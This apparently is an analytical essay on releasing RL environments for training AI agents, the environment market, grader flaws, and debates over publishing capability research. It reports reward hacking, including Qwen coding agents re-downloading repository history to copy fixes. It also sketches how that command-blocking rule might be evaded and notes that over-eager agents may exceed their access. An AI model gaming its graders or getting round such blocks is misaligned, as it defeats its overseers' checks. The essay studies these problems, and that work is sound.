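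The second method puts new bugs into programs that already work. The Qwen team started from four research projects, including SWE-Smith and SWE-Rebench, that had already packaged software with tests. It used models and rule-based edits to change the code, and kept a change only if it made the existing tests fail and undoing it made them pass again. A model then wrote a description of each problem for the agent. This produced about 800,000 tasks in more than nine programming languages.

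Every task in the second group has a known solution, which is to undo the change. A task in Agent World Model may be impossible to complete, because a model invented the task, the records and the tools. But coding pipelines depend on programs that somebody has already written and tested, and most office work has no public collection like GitHub to draw on.

The finished model, which uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, scored about 71% on SWE-bench Verified with each of three sets of agent software. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78 to 79% with the same software. The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a command line, where the finished model's best score was 36% and Claude's was 58%. The results show that a large company built a strong agent with the help of environments from public research, but not how much those environments contributed, since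 Alibaba also added a great deal of its own data and computing.

### A fixed set or the generator?

A fixed set of tasks loses its value as models improve. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would discard a task once a model's success rate on it reached 70%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's average on Agent World Model's tasks was already close to that a year ago. A frontier developer would probably find few of the 10,000 tasks worth training on today, though a small lab with an 8B model would still find plenty.

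A generator can produce new tasks when the old ones become too easy, in principle forever, though nobody has shown that here. Wang and colleagues found that new environments were still about as different from one another when the total reached 1,000 as they had been earlier. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the variety would last to 100,000.

The same generator also produces different results with different models behind it. Wang's team ran it again with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model:

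| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment code that ran | 87% | 99% | 77% |
| How feasible the tasks were (out of 5) | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Environments with at least one bug | 83% | 89% | 100% |
| Bugs per environment | 2.7 | 2.1 | 3.8 |

Wang and colleagues call the pipeline "largely model-agnostic", and the variety of the environments hardly changed whichever model was used. But the open model made clearly worse environments. Neither of the two closed models was clearly better than the other, so better models may not improve every aspect of the output. If they do improve it overall, a frontier developer can run a published generator with an unreleased model and, without any further publication, get better environments than anyone else can.

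A fixed set has advantages over a generator for research. Yang and colleagues could compare their method with two earlier ones because all three used the same tasks. People can also correct a fixed set and republish it, whereas a flaw in a generator will recur in every new set until someone fixes the generator.

Withholding the generator's code after publishing a detailed paper achieves little. Wang's paper prints several of the prompts and explains each stage, so a competent programmer with a coding agent could probably rebuild it in weeks. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Tongyi group had also described pipelines for making environments before Agent World Model, and DeepSeek's had produced thousands of them. Releasing one more generator of this kind would therefore probably speed up progress only slightly.

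### What developers describe and release

University researchers have so far been more willing to release environments than companies that train large models. The table compares Agent World Model with two open-weight models from early 2026. GLM-5 comes from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University (*GLM-5*, 2026).

| | Agent World Model | GLM-5 | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers describe | Every stage of generation, with costs, prompts and reward rules | The order of the RL stages, and software that lets agents keep working while the model trains | How they make coding tasks, penalise bad attempts and block cheating |
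| What they say they release | The generator and 1,000 environments | Code and model weights | Two versions of the weights |
| Trained agents | Up to 14 billion parameters | 744 billion parameters | 80 billion parameters |

The GLM-5 team trained its model on reasoning first, then on agent tasks, then on general requests. It used distillation between the stages to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned earlier. This method is useful to a developer that already has environments, but a university group could do little with it.

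Alibaba's Qwen team built on open projects and described how it had extended them. Its release announcement covers the trained model but doesn't mention the 800,000 tasks, and MegaFlow, the software that runs them, is an internal system. So the open projects got less help from Alibaba than they gave it, although they can still learn from its description and the model's weights.

### The market

Most frontier developers buy environments or build their own. Barber and Denain found that contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. Many of their numbers come from founders of companies that sell environments, who benefit if buyers think good ones are scarce and expensive. A researcher at a newer lab mentioned somewhat smaller contracts, of $300,000 to $500,000.

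The largest figure comes second-hand from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Anthropic may not have spent that much, and the sum would still be small next to computing costs. One projection put OpenAI's research computing for 2026 at about $19 billion.

Labs pay for quality because training on a bad task wastes computing money. Mechanize, which sells environments and can use a high figure to justify its prices, estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. If that is right, a free task with a broken grader can waste far more money than a good task costs.

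A seller can offer the same environment to several labs or to only one. Two founders independently said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much. A seller that could otherwise supply four or five labs would need about that much just to replace the lost sales, so the multiple doesn't necessarily measure how much buyers value secrecy. It does show that some buyers think it is worth paying extra to keep a set of tasks from their rivals.

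Labs also build environments themselves, partly to keep their priorities confidential. A vendor that receives an order for 500 tax-return tasks can guess what the next model will be good at. One founder said there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". Vendors often don't know whether a customer uses their environments for RL or to record good attempts for a model to imitate.

This secrecy can spread mistakes. If a company sells an environment with a broken grader to four labs, each lab has to find the flaw on its own, and any lab that misses it will train its model to exploit the flaw. The labs have no good way to warn one another without revealing what they bought.

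Prime Intellect's Environments Hub is an open alternative where anyone can publish environments. The company pays bounties for the ones it wants, including tasks from AI research, questions from textbooks and versions of well-known benchmarks. A hub like this could help small labs more than a single large release, because people can add new tasks as models improve, but somebody has to check what they add. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that people often use AI to write buggy copies of websites, and that this has produced many useless environments.

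### Hidden flaws

Generated environments contain many flaws. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 inspect 100 environments and compared the results with EnvScaler's. The ends of each range in the table are the two models' results.

| | Agent World Model | EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|
| Environments with at least one bug | 74–83% | 83–88% |
| Bugs per environment | 2.7–4.1 | 1.8–2.2 |
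| Tasks that a bug makes impossible | 12–14% | 47–57% |

Many of these bugs are minor. By the team's own assessment, 44% of the bugs in its environments involved unusual inputs that the program didn't handle, and only about 4% of training attempts ran into an environment error. Impossible tasks are more serious, because the agent may earn a low reward even if it does everything right.

The figures for EnvScaler come from a rival generator's developers and seem inconsistent with EnvScaler's own tests, in which Song and colleagues had Claude rate their environments. The average rating was above 8.5 on each of three measures of code quality. The two results could both be right, because a tool for cancelling orders, for example, can work perfectly even if the environment's records contain no order to cancel.

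Flaws also make it hard to tell whether a task is difficult or broken. The Qwen models failed between 24 and 28% of Agent World Model's training tasks throughout training, and Wang's team takes this as evidence that the tasks are challenging. If 12 to 14% of all the tasks are impossible, broken tasks could account for about half of the ones the models never solved. Outsiders can check a given task by looking for a solution, but they need the environments as well as the paper to do so.

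A grader that rewards the wrong thing is worse than an impossible task, because it trains the agent to cheat. Yang and colleagues had to filter tasks with such graders out of EnvScaler. They looked for successful attempts in which the agent had used an identifier it had no legitimate way of knowing, such as an invented account number. They replayed each attempt without the suspicious action and dropped the task if the reward fell. They don't say how many tasks they dropped. Yang's group did not build EnvScaler, but could find this weakness because it had the graders.

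Alibaba found a similar problem in its own environments. Earlier research had shown that coding agents can copy repairs from a project's later history, so the team removed that history as a standard precaution. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes how, later in training, the agents started reconnecting their copy of the project to GitHub or downloading it again to recover the history. The team couldn't cut off the internet because agents need it to install software, so it blocked any command that contained both a code repository's address and a word such as "git" or "curl". After inspecting attempts by hand, the team concluded that the cheating had effectively stopped.

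That disclosure helps other developers even without the tasks, because they can now watch for the same trick. But outsiders can't test whether the rule works. An agent might, for example, get around it by writing a short script that assembles the address from pieces, so the full address never appears in a command. Alibaba's engineers may have checked for this, but the model's users can't verify that.

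The grading model can be unreliable as well. Wang and colleagues had each of three models judge the same 100 attempts five times. GPT-5.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded for 9% of the attempts, and Qwen3.5 for 24%. Agent World Model's graders are only partly public because they use a closed model as the judge. A lab that can't or won't use one will train on noisier rewards than the paper's.

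### When tests become training material

A test for agents has the same parts as a training environment: a task, tools, a starting state and a grader. Anyone who publishes a test therefore also publishes an environment that can be used for training. Prime Intellect's versions of well-known benchmarks make it even easier to turn tests into training environments. Training is also the bigger business. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for tests by 10 or 20 to one.

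A developer can remove the test questions from its training tasks, as Alibaba says it did, but it is much harder to decide what to do about tasks that merely resemble the test. EnvScaler's models did better than Agent World Model's on τ²-bench and worse on the other two benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the tasks EnvScaler started from overlap with τ²-bench. Song and colleagues had tested for this kind of effect on BFCLv3 by training one model on the half of their environments most similar to the benchmark and another on the least similar half. The two models scored nearly the same, which suggests that similarity to BFCLv3 made little difference, but Song and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment for τ²-bench.

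Keeping every test secret would make grading errors far harder for outsiders to find. Researchers had to correct SWE-bench, τ²-bench and another popular benchmark, WebArena, because their graders had marked some attempts wrongly. A reasonable compromise is to publish the environments that agents train in, with their graders, and keep a separate set of tests private. Evaluators can use a generator to make private tests that no model has seen. But if developers have trained agents on thousands of environments from the same generator, the agents will have learned its patterns, and their scores will overstate how well they do real-world work.

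### Who gains from a release?

Small labs gain the most from free environments, but they still have to pay for training. Yang and colleagues trained a 4B model on high-end chips, and each round took about 25 minutes, so 200 rounds took roughly three and a half days. They repeated this for every method and every random seed. A university group can manage a few such runs with a small model, but not with one the size of GLM-5.

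Second-tier developers have the computing power and may gain more in absolute terms, as Alibaba did from the open coding projects. Frontier developers can already make or buy better environments than any public ones, so a release matters to them mainly if it contains an idea they lack, such as a way to generate long tasks with graders that strong models can't cheat. Neither Agent World Model nor EnvScaler contains anything close to that.

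People worried about acceleration might still object that every release gives more developers a ready-made way to train agents to pursue goals, whatever they intend to use those agents for. There is some evidence that this training can make an agent too eager. On the BFCLv3 cases where the right response is not to call a tool, the 8B model's score fell from 76 to 71 after training in Agent World Model, though the 4B and 14B models' scores hardly changed. Wang and colleagues blame their reward rule, which favours using tools. They also warn that their environments don't teach an agent to respect limits on access, so an over-eager one could read data without permission or make changes it can't undo.

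Keeping the environments secret wouldn't correct this, because the developer would still train on them. If they are public, other people can add tasks in which the agent should stop and ask, or should leave a record alone even though it has the tools to delete it.

The case for releasing fixed sets of environments of the present quality is fairly strong, because they offer little to frontier labs, they help small labs, and outsiders have already found flaws in them. A developer whose generator is well ahead of the public ones has a better reason to keep it private. It could still let outsiders estimate how many of its environments are broken by examining a random sample. The outsiders would have to draw the sample themselves, because the developer could otherwise pick tasks it had already repaired. If they examined 100 tasks and found 12 with faulty graders, the true share would probably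 be between 7% and 20%. A rival would learn little from 100 tasks out of 100,000.

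## Should safety researchers publish work that makes agents more capable?

People who think powerful AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether to publish work that helps with safety but also makes models more useful. Much of the argument goes back to RL from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements as the reward. OpenAI researchers who were worried about AI risk did much of the early work on RLHF, and the company later used it to train ChatGPT.

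### The dispute over RLHF

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He was mainly interested in how to train a model when people can't easily judge its work, and he thought researchers needed to get the simple version working first. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended that decision two months after ChatGPT came out. His argument has five main premises:

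1. Other people would have developed RLHF sooner or later. This is an empirical claim, though about a history that never happened.
2. RLHF added little to what companies could earn at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. This is also empirical.
3. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so they add little to its progress by accident. This is empirical, and somebody could in principle measure it.
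4. If researchers hold back a useful method, people underestimate what AI can do, and progress is faster and more abrupt once they notice. This is a forecast.
5. RLHF let safety researchers study harder problems sooner, which was worth more than the time lost. Whether it did so is empirical, but how much that was worth is partly a judgement.

Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is a little over three days.

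The AI safety company Conjecture replied three weeks later. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) relies on different premises:

1. Few researchers work at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT the market put little pressure on them, so an idea that looks obvious can go untried. This is empirical.
2. Progress compounds, so a small early step has large effects later. This is partly empirical and partly mathematics.
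3. If every safety researcher dismisses their own contribution as small, the contributions add up. This is arithmetic, but the total depends on how much each person really adds.
4. Nobody can clearly separate drawing out the unused abilities of existing models from discovering new ones, and nobody knows which abilities are safe. This is partly a question of definition and partly a claim about the state of the science.
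5. Money and prestige already reward capabilities work, and any group can do it without consulting the others, so the case for it should have to be overwhelming. This is a principle about the burden of proof, based on an empirical claim about incentives.

The history of RLHF gives some support to Conjecture's view that others would not have done the work soon. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab that set up its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put that interval at a year and a half, but it was two and a half years, which strengthens his point. Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models, had also moved to DeepMind. The basic method had been public since 2017,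 so the papers alone apparently did not persuade many companies to invest in it.

Both sides also cite the history of chain-of-thought prompting, asking a model to write out its steps before answering. According to Conjecture, a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew about the technique for a few years before it became widely known, and the delay slowed progress considerably. Christiano has argued that several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that it failed to spread because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique didn't yet work very well. Both accounts could be right. People can discover an idea quickly and still take years to recognize its value, as seems to have happened with RL on chains of thought before o1. A paper that proves an old idea is valuable could therefore speed up the field more than one with a new idea and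 weak results.

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT. Habryka thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano compared two OpenAI models from 2022, one trained to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly and the other trained with RLHF, and thought the difference was modest. He thought ChatGPT's ease of use and conversational design mattered more. Other commenters noted that the two models might have had different pre-training data, so the comparison can't show how much difference RLHF made.

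Habryka's and Christiano's estimates of the damage from ChatGPT were closer than they first seemed. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano found this implausible until he learned that Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made the increase 2 to 5%. Christiano guessed that such an increase might bring very powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would do three to five times as much to shorten timelines as other AI investment, which would turn Christiano's one or two weeks into roughly three to ten. All these estimates are guesses about ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was only part of it.

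Conjecture's point about compounding is weaker than it looks. Suppose capability doubles every year and a paper raises it by 5% today. The gap keeps growing, but every later level of capability arrives about 26 days early, whether it was one year away or ten. Conjecture is worried about when somebody will deploy a lethal system, so the difference in time is what matters. To bring that date forward by more than 26 days, the paper would also have to raise the rate of growth, for example by attracting investors or new researchers.

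The argument that small contributions add up is harder to dismiss. If a hundred researchers each brought powerful AI three days closer, together they would bring it 300 days closer. The total would be much smaller if most of them did something that others were about to do. Christiano complained that people credit so many separate events with large effects that the effects would add up to more than all the progress there has been.

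Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference to safety either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters. That's right, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If RLHF would otherwise have arrived a year later, we would need to know what safety researchers and companies each did with the extra year to judge the decision, and nobody has measured this.

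### Christiano's case for openness about agents

In the summer of 2023, Christiano made a similar argument about agents. He wanted ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, to share more of what it learned, including its tests, its results, descriptions of what agents did well and badly, and small design improvements that it could not easily separate from the results. He did not recommend deliberately speeding up the development of agents.

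At that time an agent was usually an ordinary language model inside a program, often called a scaffold, that repeatedly prompted it for the next step. The best-known was AutoGPT. The model wrote a plan, the program carried out a step and returned the result, and the model then proposed the next step, although nobody had trained it on the whole job.

Christiano favored sharing mainly because people who underestimate AI prepare badly for it. A company that doesn't know what its model can do may protect the weights too weakly, and governments respond mostly to capabilities they have seen. He thought better understanding could realistically cut the risk by tens of percent, and made a "wild guess" that sharing information about capabilities did five to ten times as much good as harm. Developers already have a fairly good sense of what their own models can do, so most of the new information would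 go to people outside the field.

He also worried about unused potential, which people in this debate call an overhang. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and perhaps only millions on turning them into agents. If somebody later made that small investment, AI could improve suddenly. Improving agents now would use up some of the easy gains and slow progress later.

Suppose work on agents today uses up one day of the time left before very powerful AI, but slower progress later gives back *r* days. If a later day is worth *v* times as much as a day now, the trade is worthwhile when *r* × *v* is greater than 1. Christiano's best guess for *r* was 0.5, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He thought a later day was probably worth twice as much for technical safety work, because researchers could study the dangerous systems themselves, and possibly more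 for policy. The table shows the net gain or loss, measured in days at today's value.

| Days given back later (*r*) | A later day is worth 2 | A later day is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano's main estimates therefore break even, which fits his ambivalence about speeding agents up. Conjecture had already rejected deliberately using up an overhang. If early success attracts more investment later, *r* could even be negative. Christiano thought the past ten years of AI suggested otherwise, but he didn't present the evidence.

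The argument for using up unused potential is probably weaker now, even by his own reasoning. He expected neglected research to give back the most time, because spending on it can still grow quickly. Developers now spend so much on environments and computing for RL that training agents is no longer neglected.

Finally, Christiano argued that agents built from readable steps are easier to oversee. If a scaffold divides a job into parts that people understand, they can see what the agent is doing and intervene. Better scaffolds would also let people get useful work out of weaker models, which he thought were less likely to deceive people. If two agents were equally capable, he preferred a weaker model in a good scaffold to a stronger model without one.

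Habryka objected that the field would not develop this way. AutoGPT did not really work, he wrote, and dividing a task into parts hardly ever did better than a well-written prompt. He expected developers to train models end to end, rewarding them for the outcome of a whole task and leaving them to work out the steps. He thought this was among the worst ways to build agents, because they would be hard to check. Someone replied that Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft fairly well, got worse when its creators removed parts of the scaffold. Despite his objection, Habryka thought sharing information about capabilities was probably good overall.

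### How developers train agents now

Habryka was largely right about the training. The developers of GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next used RL on agent tasks, and an industry now sells environments for it. Christiano had guessed that end-to-end training would make "at most marginal differences", probably smaller than those RLHF had made. But in mathematics it made a very large difference. R1-Zero scored about twice as high on the AIME as DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. The published gains for agents, such as those from Agent World Model, are smaller but substantial.

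Christiano also predicted that models trained this way would keep using tools made for people and reasoning steps that people could follow at least superficially. This prediction has held up better. R1-Zero still reasoned in ordinary words, and Alibaba's coding agents cheated with standard commands that the engineers could recognise.

DeepSeek added a reward to stop its model from mixing languages in its reasoning, and this slightly reduced the model's performance. A developer that cares only about scores therefore has an incentive to let the reasoning become harder to read.

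Readable reasoning can also be incomplete. In later comments on Christiano's argument, one person cited experiments in which models were poor at combining even two or three facts without writing down the steps. Habryka answered that models can solve many hard problems immediately, with no visible reasoning. Both claims can be true if models need to write only when a problem is near the limit of their ability. The written steps would then be most informative on the hardest tasks, but a model could leave out easier reasoning, including a simple decision to cheat. Outsiders often can't check even the written reasoning of closed models, since companies such as OpenAI have hidden the raw text.

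Christiano also thought that agents like AutoGPT might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, because nobody was training them to maximise a measured score. That expectation no longer holds, because developers now train agents to maximise such scores, and reward hacking has appeared in Alibaba's agents and in EnvScaler's tasks.

This narrows his case for sharing improvements to agents. Someone who finds a better way to divide a job among several models that exchange human-readable messages can still claim that the method makes agents safer as well as more capable. But most improvements now concern rewards, environments or the order of training, and his argument about readable steps gives no reason to publish those. Even publishing a test does more to help others build capable agents than it did in 2023, because developers can use its tasks and grader as a training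 environment.

His case for sharing test results is still strong, because governments can learn from scores what agents can do, while developers learn almost nothing about how to build one. One commenter worried that labs would compete for the highest score on tests of dangerous capabilities, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task without naming the model. ARC Evals replied that it had so far published the number of agents that completed each task, which makes it similarly hard to rank the models.

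### What other safety researchers thought

Many people who worry about AI risk agreed with Christiano about measurement. In November 2023, Ajeya Cotra invited researchers to apply for grants from Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving (Cotra, 2023, *Two New Requests for Proposals*). One call was for benchmarks that test agents on realistic tasks, and the other was for different ways of studying what language models can do. Cotra expected this work to bring superhuman AI closer, but thought the benefits outweighed this.

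She worried that she might be subject to the "unilateralist's curse". When several groups can each take an action alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Suppose ten funders consider a harmful project and each has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it is good. If they judge independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will fund it.

Cotra therefore asked 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on AI risk for several years. She tried to include academics, policy researchers, staff of AI companies and different schools of thought. Thirty answered. Those who let her name them included Christiano, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study* gives their overall views of the funding, leaving aside whether the money could do more good elsewhere:

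| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Even if all 17 people who didn't respond had opposed the funding, 25 of the 47 would still have favoured it. But Cotra chose whom to ask, and many of these people know one another and read the same arguments, so their answers are not 30 independent pieces of evidence. They were also less sure than the table suggests, since 11 said their first instinct was to feel torn.

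Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered "No idea". He thought tests might miss the real dangers and give people a false sense of security. He also saw no workable plan for responding when a test showed a model was dangerous, and would have preferred an effort to set hard limits on capabilities now. This is a serious objection to Christiano's main argument, because better information reduces risk only if somebody acts on it.

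Habryka answered "Lean positive", but only if the grants did not pay for much frontier research on agents. A $5 million project to train advanced models in a wide variety of games seemed bad to him, but training runs under about $1 million were probably fine. The calls for proposals excluded projects to build more capable agents, though Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy acknowledged that people sometimes have to put work into an agent to find out what a model can do.

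The survey is good evidence that experienced safety researchers supported funding better measurements in 2023. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would have supported publishing a new way to train agents, and Habryka's answer suggests that some would not have.

### MIRI's private research

MIRI, a non-profit then based in Berkeley, had tried a much stricter policy. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), written by Soares, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. This went further than Anthropic's later rule against publishing capabilities research because it also covered safety research. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called it the most extreme reaction it had seen,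 at a time when AI researchers routinely posted papers online before peer review.

MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would make AI easier to understand and control, and Soares thought nobody could predict where such concepts would lead. He said they could turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result so the user knows how large the error could be, but doesn't make computers any faster. In that case, MIRI should spread them widely. But they could also be more like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Publishing them might then speed up AI in ways that took years to appear.

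Soares also thought secrecy would help the research itself. Some MIRI staff avoided whole areas of thought because they might lead to dangerous ideas, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Staff would also spend less time explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders. He admitted the policy would make it harder to work with people elsewhere who cared about the same problems.

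The private research did not succeed. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* reported that the project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that most of MIRI's other work was still private by default. Soares did not know whether the team had executed the project badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee wrote that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, though he still thought it had been the right bet. In 2023 MIRI decided to prioritize policy and public communication over research.

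This doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure, since plenty of public research on the same problem has also made slow progress. But outsiders couldn't find the mistake early, and other researchers still can't easily tell which of MIRI's ideas are not worth trying. The benefit of secrecy is also hard to see. MIRI was looking for an alternative to the way companies train models, so companies might have had little use for its ideas even if it had published everything. A commenter on the fundraiser asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets, and thought that withholding most of its work was a poor way to raise money from the public.

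MIRI's reasons also apply less well to agents. Soares worried about abstract ideas whose uses might take years to appear. Someone with a new method for training agents can usually measure how much it improves the agent, and has a fair idea of who would want to use the method.

### What makes a result worth publishing

The strongest reason to publish is that safety researchers need the result and can't easily get it any other way. A test that shows when agents cheat, or a description of a flaw in a common type of grader, clearly qualifies. A method that raises success on office tasks from 30% to 45% might help someone study stronger agents, but they could also do that by waiting for the next model. Researchers should be able to name the safety work they expect to follow and who would do it, because the possibility that a result "might help with alignment" is too vague to justify giving frontier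 developers something they lack.

Publishing a result does less harm and less good if others would soon find it anyway, as in the dispute over RLHF. But the benefit can still be large if those others would keep the result secret. If three frontier labs will each discover a method within six months and say nothing, publishing it speeds them up by at most six months, but it may be the only way outside safety researchers learn about it. This reason for publishing is stronger when frontier labs publish less. Labs published more when Christiano began working on RLHF, so he could more reasonably expect that outsiders would soon hear about anything a lab discovered.

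The effect of publishing also depends on who already has the result. If the frontier labs have it and outside researchers don't, publishing mainly helps outsiders and the developers trying to catch up. If the frontier labs lack it, they may gain the most, because they have the computing power to use it on the strongest models. Safety researchers often can't tell whether the labs already have a result. Those with friends at the labs can make a better guess, but even OpenAI reportedly misjudged what its rivals knew about RL on chains of thought.

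These considerations conflict when a method would help safety research a great deal and the frontier labs don't have it. One example would be a way to keep an agent following its user's instructions over hundreds of steps. It would give safety researchers a more obedient agent to study, but it would also let every developer build agents that could finish much longer jobs.

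## Would it be safer to publish everything, or to inform only outside reviewers?

A researcher deciding whether to publish one paper can't change what other labs keep secret, but an industry-wide rule could change how much any lab gains from a discovery. If every developer had to share every finding immediately, a developer that invested in a new training method would get no lead from it and might invest less. That would weaken the pressure on leading labs to hurry, though publication would also make methods easier to adopt and combine. OpenAI and Anthropic instead show sensitive work to only a few outside reviewers and negotiate with them over what the public may read.

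### Why full publication could slow a race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) turns this argument into an economic model. Three labs have AI that automates machine-learning engineering and are trying to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses a fixed 5% of its computing for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

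Going slower has a benefit in the model because safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more when it reaches each level of capability. Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it. For a racing lab, this hurdle is

hurdle = *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount later income, *κ* is how strongly a head start affects the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the surviving labs' total value. With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. The hurdle is measured in cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period. If one rule set the same pace for every lab, the hurdle would be *r* alone, or 0.25%, because a delay that applies to everyone doesn't lower any lab's chance of winning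 the prize.

A racing lab's hurdle is higher for two reasons. The lab gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own third of the damage from the danger it adds, and it also improves its chance of winning at its rivals' expense. Full publication removes both reasons. All the labs work from the same findings, so none can get ahead. One lab's extra research brings the shared arrival date forward by only a third as much, so the lab's benefit shrinks to match its share of the damage. The labs then choose the same pace as they would under a common rule.

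| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the last stretch | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, if a head start did not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule or full publication | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

None of these figures is a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set *κ* so that racing labs would spend half their computing on research. When Gan started from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule still cut research to 0.72% of computing and the danger to 3.8%.

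The result depends more on two other assumptions. If safety knowledge did not build up over time, an extra month would only prolong exposure to dangerous models, and the labs would not slow down even under a common rule. The model also leaves out what labs earn from customers along the way. Spending 0.06% of computing on research means almost stopping for years. A real company that shared all its findings could still make money by selling a better model, so it would probably move much faster.

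Even if labs published everything, they would still have different numbers of chips. Gan assumes that labs with the same findings all arrive on the same day, but a lab with ten times the computing power would still train the next model first. Labs might keep racing by building data centres, which would reward money more and clever methods less.

### What happens if some findings stay private

Gan notes that real publication could fall short because labs might publish late, keep some research private, or help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

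Even a modest delay brings back some of the competition between labs. Suppose a lab publishes everything after six months, the length of DeepMind's reported embargo, and this gives it a six-month lead at the finish. With Gan's *κ*, its odds of beating each rival rise by a factor of about 1.6, and its chance of winning the prize rises from 33% to 44%.

Private research is harder to deal with, because a secret becomes more valuable when everyone else publishes. A lab that hides one good method has that method plus all of its rivals' published work. Someone would have to check that labs were not holding anything back, and Gan says that full publication does not enforce itself.

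A single lab that publishes everything while its rivals publish nothing gets none of the protection the model describes. Its rivals still compete with one another and can now use its findings too. Gan did not model this case, but two other results are relevant. When one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the danger falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. One lab's example therefore has a limited effect even when that lab slows its own research. If publication also helped a fourth lab reach the frontier, the race would speed up, as the table shows. In a second version of the model, where each new lab adds its own danger, labs do not always race harder as their number grows, but the total danger still rose in every case Gan calculated.

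Partial publication, the only kind a lab can choose today, could make a race worse even if complete publication would slow it.

### When it is dangerous to know a rival's position

Developers in a race can cut corners on safety to gain capability. In an earlier model, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied the narrower question of whether the race is safer when developers know how capable their rivals are.

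The answer depends on how decisive capability is, meaning how much being more capable raises a developer's chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, no developer cuts corners on safety, because a slightly better chance of winning isn't worth the risk of an accident. When it is moderate, the danger is greatest if each developer knows only its own capability, because it may wrongly believe it has fallen behind. Public information is the most dangerous only when decisiveness is high, because two developers that know they are almost level will then take large risks for a small edge.

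This model built on a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the more capable side always won. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought that was unrealistic and pointed out that top labs published results on capabilities while still investing in safety. They also warned readers not to let any one model, including theirs, change their minds too much.

The model covers knowledge of capability. A lab can reveal its capability by publishing test scores without revealing its training methods, but a paper on a training method usually reveals both the method and the capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore give labs a reason to disclose how good their systems are, at least while leads remain uncertain, but no reason to disclose how they built them.

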